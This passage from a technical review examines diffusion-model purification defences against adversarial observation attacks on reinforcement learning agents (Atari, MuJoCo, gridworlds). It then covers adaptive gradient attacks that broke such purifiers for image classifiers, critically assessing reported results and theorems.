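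These assumptions fit Pong poorly. The next frame follows almost entirely from the current one, so moving the ball by a pixel can change the probability of a particular next frame from 1 to 0. That rules out a very small $l_p$, and the bound then multiplies $l_p$ by the enormous number of possible frames. Even with $l_p=0$, which would mean that the next state didn't depend on the current one, the bound allows a loss of about 155 when $l_r=1$, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1/255. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no agent can lose more than 100. The bound does shrink in proportion to ε, but it gives no useful figure for the Atari agents.

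### Results in Pong and Freeway

The table gives average scores over ten episodes, for Pong and then Freeway. RADIAL, like SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN, is a robust training method.

| Agent | No attack | PGD, 1/255 | PGD, 15/255 | PA-AD, 3/255 | PA-AD, 15/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 21 / 34 | −21 / 0 | −21 / 0 | −19 / 0 | −21 / 0 |
| SA-DQN | 21 / 30 | 21 / 30 | −20.8 / 0 | 18.7 / 9.5 | −20 / 0 |
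| WocaR-DQN | 21 / 31.2 | 21 / 31.2 | −21 / 21.6 | 19.7 / 12.3 | −21 / 21.6 |
| RADIAL | 21 / 33.4 | 21 / 33.4 | −21 / 21.6 | 21 / 33.4 | −19 / 21.6 |
| DP-DQN-O | 19.9 / 28.8 | 19.9 / 29.1 | 19.7 / 28.9 | 19.9 / 28.3 | 19.3 / 28.8 |
| DP-DQN-F | 20.8 / 31.2 | 20.4 / 30.0 | 18.3 / 30.7 | 20.0 / 31.4 | 18.2 / 28.9 |

In Pong, DP-DQN-O still wins easily at an attack budget of 15/255, where all three robust training methods lose almost every point. The robust policies were trained to withstand much smaller changes, but DP-DQN's policy was also trained only against attacks of 1/255. For budgets up to 3/255, RADIAL does better than either version of DP-DQN in both games and needs no purifier.

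The attacks lower DP-DQN-O's score by almost nothing, so nearly all of its loss comes from the defence itself. In Pong the loss is about one point. In Freeway, where the agent guides a chicken across a busy road, the loss is larger than it looks because an agent can score 21.6 without using the screen. Sun and Zheng found that WocaR-DQN got this score by always moving forward. An undefended DQN scores 12.4 points more than that when nobody attacks, but DP-DQN-O scores only 7.2 more and DP-DQN-F 9.6 more.

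Sun and Zheng adjusted the purifier to the attack, so only the trained policy is independent of the attacker's budget, although they describe their whole method that way. DP-DQN-O used more reverse steps at the largest budget. In Pong, DP-DQN-F used different combinations of added noise, reverse steps and distilled model for different attacks, with noise ranging from 1 to 10 grey levels. A defender wouldn't know which setting to choose. The Freeway results are more convincing here because only the number of reverse steps changed, from two to four. Sun and Zheng report that extra reverse steps don't reduce the score, which would let a defender always use the larger number, but they tested this in Freeway under PGD at 15/255, where extra cleaning is least likely to do harm.

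Sun and colleagues, a team that included both creators of DP-DQN, later retested it in Freeway and got similar scores. They ran PGD, MinBest and PA-AD at 1/255 and 15/255, plus a version of PA-AD that links the perturbations at successive steps. DP-DQN scored between 28.5 and 30.8 in all seven tests. Its action changed on 3% to 10% of steps, and some of those changes probably came from the purifier's randomness, because PGD caused no more of them at 15/255 than at 1/255. The team argues that such defences succeed because pixel-bounded attacks can barely alter what a frame shows. Its own attack, SHIFT, alters the content and cut DP-DQN's score to as little as 7.4.

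Speed is the main practical obstacle. In Pong, DP-DQN-O processed 6.6 frames per second, compared with 502 for SA-DQN and 635 for WocaR-DQN. Atari games run at 60 frames per second, so DP-DQN-O could not keep up even if it acted only on every fourth frame. DP-DQN-F processed 93 frames per second, which is fast enough for Atari but less than a fifth of SA-DQN's speed, so Sun and Zheng are generous in calling it comparable to the other methods. Training took about 50 hours for DP-DQN-O and 43 for DP-DQN-F, including the time to train the original DQN, compared with 38 for SA-DQN and 50 for WocaR-DQN.

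DP-DQN also needs an attack-free environment for training. Sun and Zheng trained the policy in a version of Freeway under constant PGD attack, keeping 30 clean episodes for the diffusion model. DP-DQN-F then scored 29.4 without an attack at test time and 23.6 under PA-AD at 15/255, only two points more than a policy that always moves forward.

### How much the caution adds

Sun and Zheng tested the two parts of DP-DQN-O separately and together in Pong, against PA-AD at 15/255. Diffusion alone scored 18.8, caution alone −21, and the two together 19.3. These figures show a benefit only from diffusion, although Sun and Zheng conclude that combining both ideas is important. The half-point gain from adding caution is smaller than its standard error, which is about 0.6 if the reported spreads describe variation between the ten episodes.

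Even that half point may not come from caution. The diffusion-only agent was an ordinary DQN given a single purified frame, while the full method also used a Q-network retrained on purified frames. A fairer test would compare the retrained network with one candidate and with four, changing nothing else.

The −21 for caution alone is also hard to interpret. In that test, the agent searched for the worst case among random samples within ε of the attacked frame. Random changes to thousands of pixels seldom cancel a carefully computed pattern, so nearly all samples would still contain the attack, and none would be close to the true frame. The agent's network had also been trained on purified frames, but in this test it received unpurified ones. The result shows that this kind of sampling fails, but an agent that could search all the frames within ε might do better.

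### Whether the attacks targeted the diffusion model

Sun and Zheng's theory describes an attacker who knows the agent's policy and finds the best response to it. Their training algorithm uses a weaker attacker that runs PGD against the Q-network's greedy policy, which picks the highest-valued action for the frame it receives. The defended agent never follows that policy, because it purifies the frame first and then acts cautiously.

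In the paper's appendix, Sun and Zheng describe the ten-step PGD attack used in the tests, which minimises $Q(s,\pi(\tilde s))$, but they don't say whether π includes the purifier. They don't mention gradients through the diffusion model for any of the three attacks. PGD and MinBest were most likely unaware attacks, computed on the Q-network alone. PA-AD is harder to classify because its director learns from the agent's rewards. Sun and Zheng could have trained it against the complete defended agent even if its actor took gradients only from the Q-network, but they don't say whether they did.

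An attacker could already compute gradients through the diffusion model. Ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every reverse step, so its memory use grows with the number of steps. Nie and colleagues avoided this in 2022 with the adjoint method, which recomputes the path in reverse and uses a constant amount of memory. DP-DQN-F takes only one to four reverse steps, so even ordinary backpropagation would be manageable. The attacker would still have to average over the random candidates and replace the choice of action with a smooth approximation.

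DP-DQN's scores at 15/255 therefore show mainly that diffusion removes patterns designed for a Q-network without denoising. They give little indication of how DP-DQN would perform against patterns designed to survive the denoising.

### When the false observation is also valid

Sun and Zheng tested a different defence in a small gridworld, where the agent observes only its two coordinates on a 10 by 10 map with walls. It moves half a unit at a time in one of eight directions. The agent gains 200 points for finding the gold and loses 50 for hitting the bomb and 1 for each step. The attacker can shift the reported position by up to 0.1 or 0.5. Most shifted positions are places the agent could really be, so attacked observations look much like normal ones and a diffusion model has little to correct.

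BP-DQN, the version for this setting, uses the agent's history instead. In principle, the agent starts by treating every position within ε of its first observation as possible. After each move, it works out where it could now be and discards any position more than ε from the new observation. For example, if an agent on a line observes itself at 3.0 and ε = 0.5, it could be anywhere from 2.5 to 3.5. After it moves half a unit to the right, it could be anywhere from 3.0 to 4.0. If the next observation is again 3.0, only positions from 3.0 to 3.5 fit both observations, so the range of possible positions is half as wide as before.

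Computing these sets exactly is impractical in larger state spaces, so BP-DQN approximates them with a recurrent network that tracks 30 guessed positions. The agent takes the action with the best worst-case value across those positions. Sun and Zheng trained the tracker on runs with random actions and random attacks.

| Agent | No attack | PGD, 0.5 | MinBest, 0.5 | PA-AD, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
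| DQN | 156.5 | −53 | 98.2 | −35.9 |
| SA-DQN | 20.8 | −100 | −100 | −67.8 |
| BP-DQN | 163 | 176 | 114 | 177.2 |

Caution matters much more here than in Pong. Under PGD with a budget of 0.5, history alone scored 45.7, caution alone −71, and both together 176. The 30 guesses can lie on different sides of a wall or the bomb, so an action that is good in one position may be disastrous in another. But as in Pong, the version without caution used an ordinary DQN and a single guess, so retraining may account for part of the gain.

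The comparison with robust training is weak because SA-DQN played badly even without an attack, and WocaR-DQN and RADIAL did even worse. BP-DQN scored slightly higher under PGD and PA-AD than with no attack. The differences could be chance, but these attacks clearly did it no harm. Sun and Zheng leave open whether a stronger attacker could exploit the agent's beliefs, for example by showing it a series of small false movements that gradually shift its guesses away from the true position. BP-DQN is also sensitive to its training conditions. When trained under PGD attack, it scored 102 with no attack and 13 under PA-AD at 0.5.

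BP-DQN could in principle also track the state of an Atari game, but Sun and Zheng considered this too computationally demanding for frames of 84 by 84 pixels. DP-DQN therefore cleans each frame without using the ones before it.

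## Diffusion models that rebuild the state from the trajectory

A simulated robot such as Hopper produces only 11 readings per step, far fewer than the pixels in a game frame, so it is practical for a diffusion model to clean each set of readings using earlier ones. *DMBP* (Yang and Xu, 2024) does this with a purifier called the Diffusion Model-Based Predictor.

Yang and Xu designed DMBP for offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from a fixed set of recorded runs without practising in the environment. That rules out methods such as ATLA, which train the agent against a live attacker, but a purifier can learn from the same recordings as the policy. DMBP also needs nothing from the policy it protects, and they used the same trained model with policies from five different algorithms.

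### From a noisy reading to a cleaned state

At each step t, DMBP works as follows.

1. It takes the perturbed observation $\tilde s_t$, the agent's last action $a_{t-1}$ and the last few states that it has itself cleaned, $\hat s_{t-N},\dots,\hat s_{t-1}$. For the MuJoCo robots, N is 4.
2. It multiplies $\tilde s_t$ by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}$ and treats the result as a clean state after k steps of the forward process. It adds no noise of its own at this point.
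3. It runs the reverse process from step k down to step 1. The network's noise estimate, $\xi_\theta(\tilde s^i_t, a_{t-1}, \hat s_{t-N:t-1}, i)$, depends on the action and the cleaned states as well as on the noisy one.
4. It does this 50 times in parallel and averages the results to get $\hat s_t$.
5. The policy acts on $\hat s_t$, and DMBP keeps $\hat s_t$ for the next step.

Yang and Xu average the samples to keep the cleaned state within the range of normal states. Averaging also loses one of the advantages of diffusion. If two joint angles are equally likely given the reading and the history, separate samples will show both, but the policy receives the angle halfway between them, much as it would from a denoising autoencoder.

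DMBP only has to correct readings that are somewhat wrong, not create them from pure noise, so Yang and Xu restricted the schedule to

$$\beta_i=\exp\left(-\frac{24.552}{i+3.065}-3.170\right),\qquad i=1,\dots,10.$$

With these values, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 after one step and about 0.16 after ten. This range is just wide enough to include the largest noise in the paper's main results, 0.15.

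The defender also has to choose k. The formula matches noise of 0.05 to step 4, 0.10 to step 7 and 0.15 to step 9. If k is too low, noise remains in the state, and if it is too high, the network discards accurate sensor information. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (Ada, Martius and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of steps has to be set by hand for each type of noise. The defender doesn't know the attacker's budget, so DMBP has the same practical problem as DP-DQN-F.

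The network that estimates the noise has two parts. A U-Net, which compresses its input and expands it again with shortcuts between matching layers, first extracts information from the history and the noisy state. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a stack of fully connected layers, then estimates the noise from the U-Net's output and direct copies of the noisy state, the last action and the last cleaned state. Yang and Xu found that feeding the whole history straight into an MLP gave poor estimates. They think this is partly because the last cleaned state matters more than the older ones and a plain MLP doesn't account for that.

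### How errors accumulate

DMBP's output at one step becomes its input at the next, so a mistake can outlive the observation that caused it. A simplified purifier shows when this becomes a problem. Suppose it estimates a joint angle by giving weight w to the current reading and weight 1 − w to a prediction from its last estimate. Suppose also that the robot's dynamics make any error in the last state 10% larger by the next step. If $n_t$ is the noise in the reading, the error of the estimate is

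$$e_t = 1.1\,(1-w)\,e_{t-1}+w\,n_t .$$

Ordinary diffusion training gives the purifier the true earlier states from the recordings. Predictions from these states are nearly perfect, so the purifier learns to rely on the history and almost ignore the reading. With w = 0.05, the error grows by 4.5% at each step. An initial error of 0.01 reaches 0.09 after 50 steps and 0.82 after 100, even if every reading in between is exact.

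With w = 0.2, the factor is 0.88 and the initial error nearly disappears within 50 steps. More of the sensor noise now gets through. But if the noise is random with a standard deviation of 0.1, the error settles at about 0.04, so using the history still removes more than half of the noise.

To learn the right balance, a purifier has to train on histories that contain its own mistakes. Yang and Xu's "non-Markovian" loss arranges this.

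1. Training takes N + M consecutive states from a recording and adds noise to the last M of them.
2. The model estimates the noise in the first noisy state, given the N true states before it.
3. Removing the estimated noise gives an approximate clean state, $\bar s_j=\big(\tilde s^i_j-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_i}\,\xi_\theta\big)/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_i}$. This takes one calculation instead of a full run of the reverse process.
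4. The approximate state joins the history and the oldest state drops out. The model then estimates the noise in the next state.
5. The process repeats until the end of the sequence, and the loss is the sum of all M squared errors.

M is 6 for Hopper, 4 for Walker2d and 2 for HalfCheetah. On Hopper, the last two estimates in each sequence are therefore based entirely on the model's own earlier estimates, as they will be in deployment. On HalfCheetah, three of the four states in the history used for the last estimate are still true states.

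Setting M to 1 gives the ordinary diffusion training loss. Yang and Xu tried this on recordings of an expert Hopper policy, where errors accumulate especially easily, and the accumulation became severe as training went on. This fits the simplified example, since a model needs the reading less as it gets better at predicting from true states. Raising M above 6 made little further difference.

The derivation of DMBP's loss assumes that the agent knows its first state exactly. When Ada and colleagues integrated DMBP directly into their own setting, they found that it relied on true initial states. An attacker who is present from the first step would leave the agent without a true initial state.

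### Filling in missing sensors

The same approach can replace missing sensor readings. Yang and Xu adapted a technique for repairing damaged images, in which a diffusion model fills in the missing area to match its surroundings. For a robot with broken sensors, the model starts from random noise and takes 100 reverse steps instead of 10, because it has to create the missing values rather than correct existing ones. Each step has three parts.

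1. For the working sensors, it takes the actual readings and adds the amount of noise that belongs to this step.
2. For the broken sensors, it uses the network's output, which depends on the last action and the cleaned history.
3. It joins the two, adds one step of noise back and repeats, so that the invented values can adjust to the measured ones. More repetitions make the two parts agree better but take longer.

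Yang and Xu removed one to five of the 11 readings on Hopper and of the 17 on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. They tried removing each reading on its own and, when removing several, tried 30 random groups. With DMBP trained on varied recordings, the agents scored nearly as well as with all their sensors. The comparison somewhat overstates DMBP's benefit, because the undefended policies received a zero for every missing reading, and a zero can itself be badly misleading. Filling the gaps with a simple prediction would have been a harder baseline to beat.

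Infilling could also help against an attack on a few sensors. Xiong and colleagues' detector raises an alarm when the error on any one reading is too large, so it also shows which reading may have been altered. A defence could discard that reading and use the diffusion model to rebuild it from the others. Yang and Xu did not test this, and in their experiments the purifier was given the identity of the failed sensors. This defence would not help against an attacker who slightly changes every reading.

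### Results with five offline algorithms

Yang and Xu ran their experiments on D4RL, a standard collection of recorded runs, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100. The "expert" recordings come from a skilled policy. The "medium-replay" recordings were collected while a policy trained up to a moderate level, so they include many clumsy movements. Yang and Xu defended policies trained with four general offline algorithms (BCQ, CQL, TD3+BC and Diffusion QL) and with RORL, an offline robust training method that smooths the policy and its value estimates.

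The table averages the published scores over both kinds of recording for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. The noise scale is between 0.05 and 0.15, depending on the task and recording. Each pair gives the score without DMBP, then with it.

| Policy | No noise, no DMBP | Gaussian noise | Maximal action difference | Minimum Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ | 78 | 27 / 65 | 19 / 48 | 30 / 51 |
| CQL | 89 | 48 / 75 | 30 / 74 | 57 / 72 |
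| TD3+BC | 88 | 29 / 77 | 16 / 61 | 38 / 82 |
| Diffusion QL | 91 | 35 / 82 | 20 / 55 | 52 / 67 |
| RORL | 97 | 64 / 79 | 45 / 75 | 66 / 79 |

DMBP raised every average, including RORL's, so here combining a purifier with robust training works better than robust training alone. Comparing the attacks with the noise makes the attacks look milder than they are, because Gaussian noise with a scale of 0.1 moves about a third of the readings by more than 0.1, while the attacks are limited to 0.1.

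DMBP did best with medium-replay recordings. On HalfCheetah with Gaussian noise of 0.10, Diffusion QL with DMBP scored 45.6, compared with 47.7 without noise. With expert recordings, the same noise reduced its score from 92.9 to 39.8, and RORL's from 108.5 to 32.8. Expert recordings probably contain too few stumbles for the model to learn what they look like, so it fails when the robot stumbles.

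Adding DMBP sometimes made no difference or lowered the score. With expert recordings on Hopper, it lowered RORL's score under the minimum-Q attack from 79.8 to 59.4 and Diffusion QL's from 66.7 to 59.2. Scores varied by more than 20 points between tests, so these drops may be due to chance. On Walker2d with medium-replay recordings, RORL alone scored 89.4 under noise of 0.15, about the same as without noise, so there was no loss for DMBP to recover.

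The results don't include DMBP's performance without noise, although DMBP alters every observation whether or not there is an attack. On Hopper with medium-replay recordings, DMBP can't lower the noise-free score by much, because RORL with DMBP scored 103.2 under noise of 0.10 and RORL alone scored 103.1 without noise. The expert recordings don't support the same conclusion, because scores under noise fell well short of the noise-free level.

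Both attacks in the table are random searches. At each step, the attacker draws 20 perturbations within the budget and keeps the most harmful. Against a defended agent, it first passes all 20 through DMBP and judges them by the cleaned states. These attacks are therefore adaptive, unlike any that Sun and Zheng reported for DP-DQN, but they are weak. The most harmful perturbation often pushes every reading to its limit in one direction or the other, and with 17 readings there are 131,072 such perturbations. Twenty random draws are unlikely to come close to the best of them, and the attacker uses no gradients. It also chooses each perturbation for its immediate effect, without trying to corrupt the history on which later estimates depend or to imitate a plausible next state, as the SHIFT attack of Sun and colleagues does.

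### Errors that stay the same

In the simplified purifier, random noise partly cancels out because a reading that is too high soon follows one that is too low. But if a sensor always reads 0.1 too high and w = 0.2, the error of the estimate settles where $e = 0.88e + 0.02$, at about 0.17, which is larger than the sensor's own error. An attacker could exploit this by pushing the readings in the same direction at every step.

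Ada and colleagues study steady errors that arise without an attacker, such as a robot joint that is slightly out of calibration all day. In their setting, the agent observes $o_t=s_t+b$, where the offset b stays fixed for an episode and changes before the next. The agent doesn't know b and can start anywhere. Their method, FORL, relies on the fact that a fixed offset disappears when one observation is subtracted from the next:

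$$o_t-o_{t-1}=(s_t+b)-(s_{t-1}+b)=s_t-s_{t-1}.$$

A diffusion model receives a window of these differences and the agent's actions, and generates states that could have produced them. If an agent in a maze moves north three times and then hits a wall, it must have started three steps south of a wall. Several places in the maze may fit, and the model generates all of them as candidates. FORL keeps these candidates separate, whereas DMBP would average them and might place the agent inside a wall.

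To choose between the candidates, FORL uses Lag-Llama, a general forecasting model, to predict the current offset from those of earlier episodes. It draws several forecasts and subtracts each from the observation, which gives a second set of possible states. For each coordinate, it then picks the forecast state closest to any diffusion candidate. If the forecasts place the agent at 4.1, 4.6 or 5.2 and the diffusion model at 2.0, 5.1 or 8.0, FORL chooses 5.2. Because it treats the coordinates separately, it can combine the horizontal position of one forecast state with the vertical position of another. Ada and colleagues nevertheless found that this rule worked better than four alternatives.

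They tested FORL on mazes and a simulated kitchen, with offsets taken from real time series. Averaged over six D4RL tasks, a Diffusion QL policy scored 11 on its own and 27 with the forecasts alone. Passing the forecast states through DMBP raised this only to 28, while FORL reached 49. DMBP was built for errors that fluctuate, so it did little to remove the offset that remained after forecasting. Robust training alone didn't help either. In the larger of two simple mazes, RORL scored 2.8 alone and 71.9 with FORL.

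FORL doesn't always have access to past offsets. Without forecasts, its diffusion model still scored about two and a half times as high as the undefended policy, which was similar to the methods that had forecasts. FORL also kept an advantage when the offset changed every 50 steps within an episode, because only the differences that span a change are wrong.

FORL corrects only errors that add a constant to the readings, as Ada and colleagues acknowledge. It offers no obvious protection against an ordinary bounded attack. An attacker who chooses a new perturbation at each step can change every difference by up to 2ε, and has no reason to follow a pattern that a forecasting model could learn.

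### Learning without clean observations

DMBP and FORL both learn from clean recordings. *Learning Causal States Under Partial Observability and Perturbation* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that has none, because its sensors are noisy from the start of training. The agent also observes only part of the state, such as a robot's positions without its velocities, and its rewards are noisy too.

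An ordinary diffusion model trained on noisy observations learns to generate noisy observations. Li and colleagues' method, CaDiff, assumes that each observation has already been through δ steps of the forward process. Training adds only the noise of the remaining steps, up to step K, but the reverse process runs from K to 0. The extra δ reverse steps are meant to remove the noise already in the observation. To train those steps, CaDiff needs an estimate of the clean observation. The printed formula for this estimate subtracts freshly drawn random noise, which would make the observation noisier. It should presumably subtract the noise that the network predicts.

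CaDiff also tries to keep only what matters for reward. It does this with a bisimulation metric, which counts two states as close if every action leads to similar rewards and similar next states from both:

$$d(x,y)=\max_a\big[C_r\,W(\text{rewards after } a)+C_s\,W(\text{next states after } a)\big].$$

W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, and $C_r$ and $C_s$ are weights. By this measure, erasing the ball from a Pong frame would be a large error, even though the ball covers few pixels.

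Li and colleagues prove that the expected return from the cleaned state differs from the return from the true one by at most a weighted sum of four errors, divided by $C_r(1-\gamma)$. The errors measure how coarsely the model groups similar states, how badly it has learned the metric, and how wrong its predictions of rewards and of next states are. The theorem requires $C_s\ge\gamma$ and $C_r+C_s<1$, so with γ = 0.99, $C_r$ has to be below 0.01 and the division multiplies the sum by more than 10,000. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the return can't exceed 100. An error of 0.01 in the metric is therefore enough to make the bound useless, and an error in predicting the next state counts more than 198 times as much as an equal error in the metric.

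A later theorem states that, with enough data, only the grouping error remains, but it omits the factor of 10,000 that the earlier theorem applies to this error too. Neither theorem involves an attacker.

The experiments used SAC on simulated Ant, Hopper and Walker robots that observed either only positions or only velocities, with Gaussian noise on observations and rewards. In each of the six tasks, CaDiff's return was at least 14% higher than plain SAC's and at least 29% higher than DMBP's. In the task where SAC came closest to CaDiff, DMBP must therefore have done worse than no purifier. This is weak evidence about DMBP in its intended setting, since here it had no clean data to learn from.

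The next table shows CaDiff's return at each noise scale, using the best of three values of δ.

| Noise scale | Ant, positions | Ant, velocities | Hopper, positions | Hopper, velocities | Walker, positions | Walker, velocities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 791 | 574 | 214 | 183 | 285 | 65 |
| 0.5 | 789 | 615 | 24 | 50 | 34 | 65 |
| 1.0 | 648 | 538 | 26 | 49 | 36 | 62 |

Li and colleagues' conclusion that CaDiff stays stable under strong noise holds for three of the six tasks, up to a noise scale of 0.5. In the other three, the return fell by 73% to 89% between 0.1 and 0.5, and it stayed the same after that only because it was already low. CaDiff also has to be matched to the noise, since the best δ was 1 at the lowest noise scale, 2 at the middle one, and varied by task at the highest. Each update took about 210 to 220 milliseconds, compared with 87 for DMBP and 25 for SAC.

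*ADG* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), whose team included both creators of DMBP, uses diffusion models to repair recorded training data that was corrupted by accident or tampering. This is a separate problem from false observations while the agent is in use. One diffusion model, trained only at noise levels high enough to hide the corruption, identifies suspect entries. A second learns from the remaining entries and then repairs the suspect ones. Unlike DMBP, ADG can use what happened after a corrupted state as well as before it, because the whole recording already exists.

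Liu and colleagues corrupted 30% of the data in each set of recordings. They trained policies with Decision Transformer, an offline algorithm that learns from whole sequences. When an attacker had chosen the changes to the states, repairing the states raised the policies' average score from 46 to 60. Deleting the corrupted entries was less effective for such algorithms because it broke the sequences. ADG only repairs data before training, so it doesn't protect a trained agent from an attacker who alters what it sees. ADG could supply the clean recordings that DMBP needs, but Liu and colleagues did not test the two together.

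## Attacks optimised through the purifier

An attacker who knows about a purifier can treat it and the policy as one function, $\pi(g(\tilde s))$, and run the usual gradient attack on that function.

By the chain rule, the gradient of the attacker's loss L through both networks is

$$\nabla_{\tilde s}\,L\big(\pi(g(\tilde s))\big)=J_g(\tilde s)^{\top}\,\nabla_x L\big(\pi(x)\big)\Big|_{x=g(\tilde s)},$$

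where the matrix $J_g$ records how strongly each output of the purifier responds to each input. An unaware attacker leaves $J_g$ out and spends much of the budget on changes that the purifier then erases.

Suppose a policy rates an action by $x_1+5x_2$. In normal operation the reading $x_1$ varies and $x_2$ is always 0, so the purifier returns $0.97x_1$ and 0. The attacker may move the pair of readings by a distance of 0.1.

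| Attack | Change to $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Effect on the rating without the purifier | Effect with the purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware | 0.020 and 0.098 | 0.51 | 0.019 |
| Adaptive | 0.100 and 0 | 0.10 | 0.097 |

The purifier removes 96% of the damage done by an attack that is unaware of it. An adaptive attacker can still do 19% of the damage that was possible without a purifier, about five times the 4% that remains under the unaware attack.

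A purifier can make a system more vulnerable to attack. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* tested SODEF, a defence for image classifiers that doesn't use diffusion. The classifier labelled 53.7% of attacked images correctly on its own, and 49.3% with SODEF when the attacker computed gradients through it.

Diffusion purifiers seemed safer because a diffusion model should return only images that resemble its training data. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) points out that this holds only while the network estimates the noise accurately. Its theorem shows, again through the chain rule, that a gradient attack can search for inputs on which the denoising network makes harmful errors. The theorem also states that the attack changes the network's weights, but the weights are fixed, and the theorem only writes them as if they depended on the input.

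### Computing the gradient

Some purifiers have no usable gradient. JPEG compression, for example, rounds numbers, so a tiny change to the input usually leaves the output unchanged and the derivative is zero. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced the backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to get round this. The attacker runs the real purifier forwards but replaces it with a smooth function when computing the gradient. Because a purifier's output resembles its input, the usual replacement is the identity function, which sets $J_g$ to the identity matrix.

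This works well for purifiers that change little. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses (2026)* found that JPEG and blurring stay close to the identity, while diffusion purifiers make larger, structured changes even to clean images. It also found that purification in most places weakens the perturbation or changes its direction, and seldom restores an attacked image to the original.

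Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, attacked DiffPure, the diffusion purifier of Nie and colleagues, using both BPDA and exact gradients. The classifier's accuracy was 86% under BPDA and 42% under exact gradients. Several earlier defence papers had treated BPDA as the strongest test available.

Randomness causes a different problem. A perturbation that works for one set of random numbers may fail for the next, so an attacker needs one that works on average. The standard method, expectation over transformation (EOT), averages the gradient over H runs of the purifier with fresh noise $\xi_h$:

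$$\nabla_{\tilde s}\,\mathbb E_\xi\big[L(\pi(g(\tilde s;\xi)))\big]\approx\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\nabla_{\tilde s}\,L\big(\pi(g(\tilde s;\xi_h))\big).$$

Du and colleagues used 20 runs for every step of the attack. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that averaging gradients across runs can mislead the attacker, because runs that no small perturbation can fool contribute unhelpful gradients. Their attack concentrates on the vulnerable runs. Kassis and colleagues reimplemented it with corrected gradients and found that it did little better than plain averaging against DiffPure when the classifier took a majority vote. It did worse than plain averaging against GDMP, a related purifier.

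Diffusion purifiers also run many reverse steps, and the gradient through them is a product of one matrix per step. Over 100 steps, a gradient that shrank by 10% per step would end at about 0.003% of its original size, while one that grew by 10% per step would end at almost 14,000 times its original size. *DiffAttack (2023)* lists vanishing and exploding gradients, randomness and memory use among the obstacles to testing these purifiers.

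Memory was the main practical obstacle. With ordinary backpropagation, Du and colleagues ran out of graphics memory after 150 steps of a purifier that takes 1,500, so they used gradient checkpointing, which needs less memory but takes longer.

1. The attack runs the purifier and saves only the image and the random noise at each step.
2. Starting from the last step, it recomputes that one step from the saved image and differentiates it.
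3. It passes the gradient back to the previous step, frees the memory and repeats until it reaches the input.

This gives the exact gradient but takes about twice as long, and graphics memory use no longer grows with the number of steps. The adjoint method that Nie and colleagues used is less reliable, because its gradients are only as accurate as the numerical solver. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* offers a third option, a surrogate process that removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps that fit in memory.

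Using many steps doesn't by itself make a purifier robust. In *ADBM (2024)*, a diffusion purifier with a deterministic sampler kept 41.4% accuracy under attack with one reverse step and 41.2% with 100. The amount of noise the purifier adds matters more, and DiffAttack found that purifiers that add little noise are vulnerable.

### Purifiers that failed for classifiers

MagNet is meant to resist attacks optimised through its autoencoder by picking the autoencoder at random from a collection and keeping the weights secret. Carlini and Wagner (2017) trained their own autoencoders in the same way and computed perturbations that fooled all of them. These perturbations also fooled MagNet on 99% of handwritten digits and 100% of CIFAR-10 images, and they were only slightly larger than those needed without a defence.

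Defense-GAN (2018) searches for the code whose generated image is closest to the received one, and gives the classifier the generated image. The search is a long optimisation with no convenient gradient, which seemed to make the defence harder to attack. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA and succeeded on 45% of handwritten digits. They also found images that the generator could produce and that looked like the original digit, but that the classifier got wrong. Restricting the output to what a generator can produce therefore doesn't guarantee a correct decision. PixelDefend, another purifier, moves pixels to values that are more likely under a generative model. It kept only 9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

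By 2020, most papers proposing a new defence included an adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Madry re-examined thirteen such defences and broke all of them. They recommend designing the attack for the particular defence, keeping it as simple as possible, and choosing a loss that tracks the attacker's success. Adding a term to the loss for every component of the defence can make the attack weaker. Xiong and colleagues' adaptive test runs against this advice because its combined objective had to fool a detector and a denoiser at once.

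DiffPure is the most closely scrutinised purifier. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Kassis and colleagues used a larger classifier than the others, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Test | Gradient | How the test counts a correct answer | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | Adjoint method | One purification | 70.6% |
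| Robust Evaluation, 2023 | Surrogate process | One purification | 46.8% |
| Du and colleagues, 2026 | Exact | One purification | 45.7% |
| Du and colleagues, 2026 | Exact | Average over 50 purifications | 42.8% |
| Kassis and colleagues, 2024 | Exact | Majority of 10 purifications | 39.5% |
| Kassis and colleagues, 2024 | Exact | All 10 purifications correct | 17.2% |

Most of the fall in accuracy came in 2023, when the surrogate process replaced the adjoint method. The choice of attack algorithm also mattered. PGD with averaging reduced accuracy to 46.8%, while AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks designed mainly for classifiers without randomness, reduced it only to 63.6%. Since 2023, exact gradients have lowered accuracy with a single purification by only about one percentage point.

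Other purifiers fared worse. In the 2023 tests, accuracy fell from 75.6% to 24.1% with GDMP, and from 47.2% to 0% with DISCO, which isn't a diffusion purifier. Du and colleagues applied exact gradients to the energy-based purifier with 1,500 steps, and its accuracy fell to 6.1%, from 54.9% under BPDA.

MimicDiffusion appeared secure because of a programming detail. It generates the output from pure noise and uses the received image only to guide each step. That guidance is a gradient, so an attacker has to differentiate a gradient, which standard software doesn't do by default. The original test therefore lacked a meaningful gradient and reported 92.7% accuracy. Kassis and colleagues restored the missing gradient path and measured 25.8% under a majority vote over 128 purifications.

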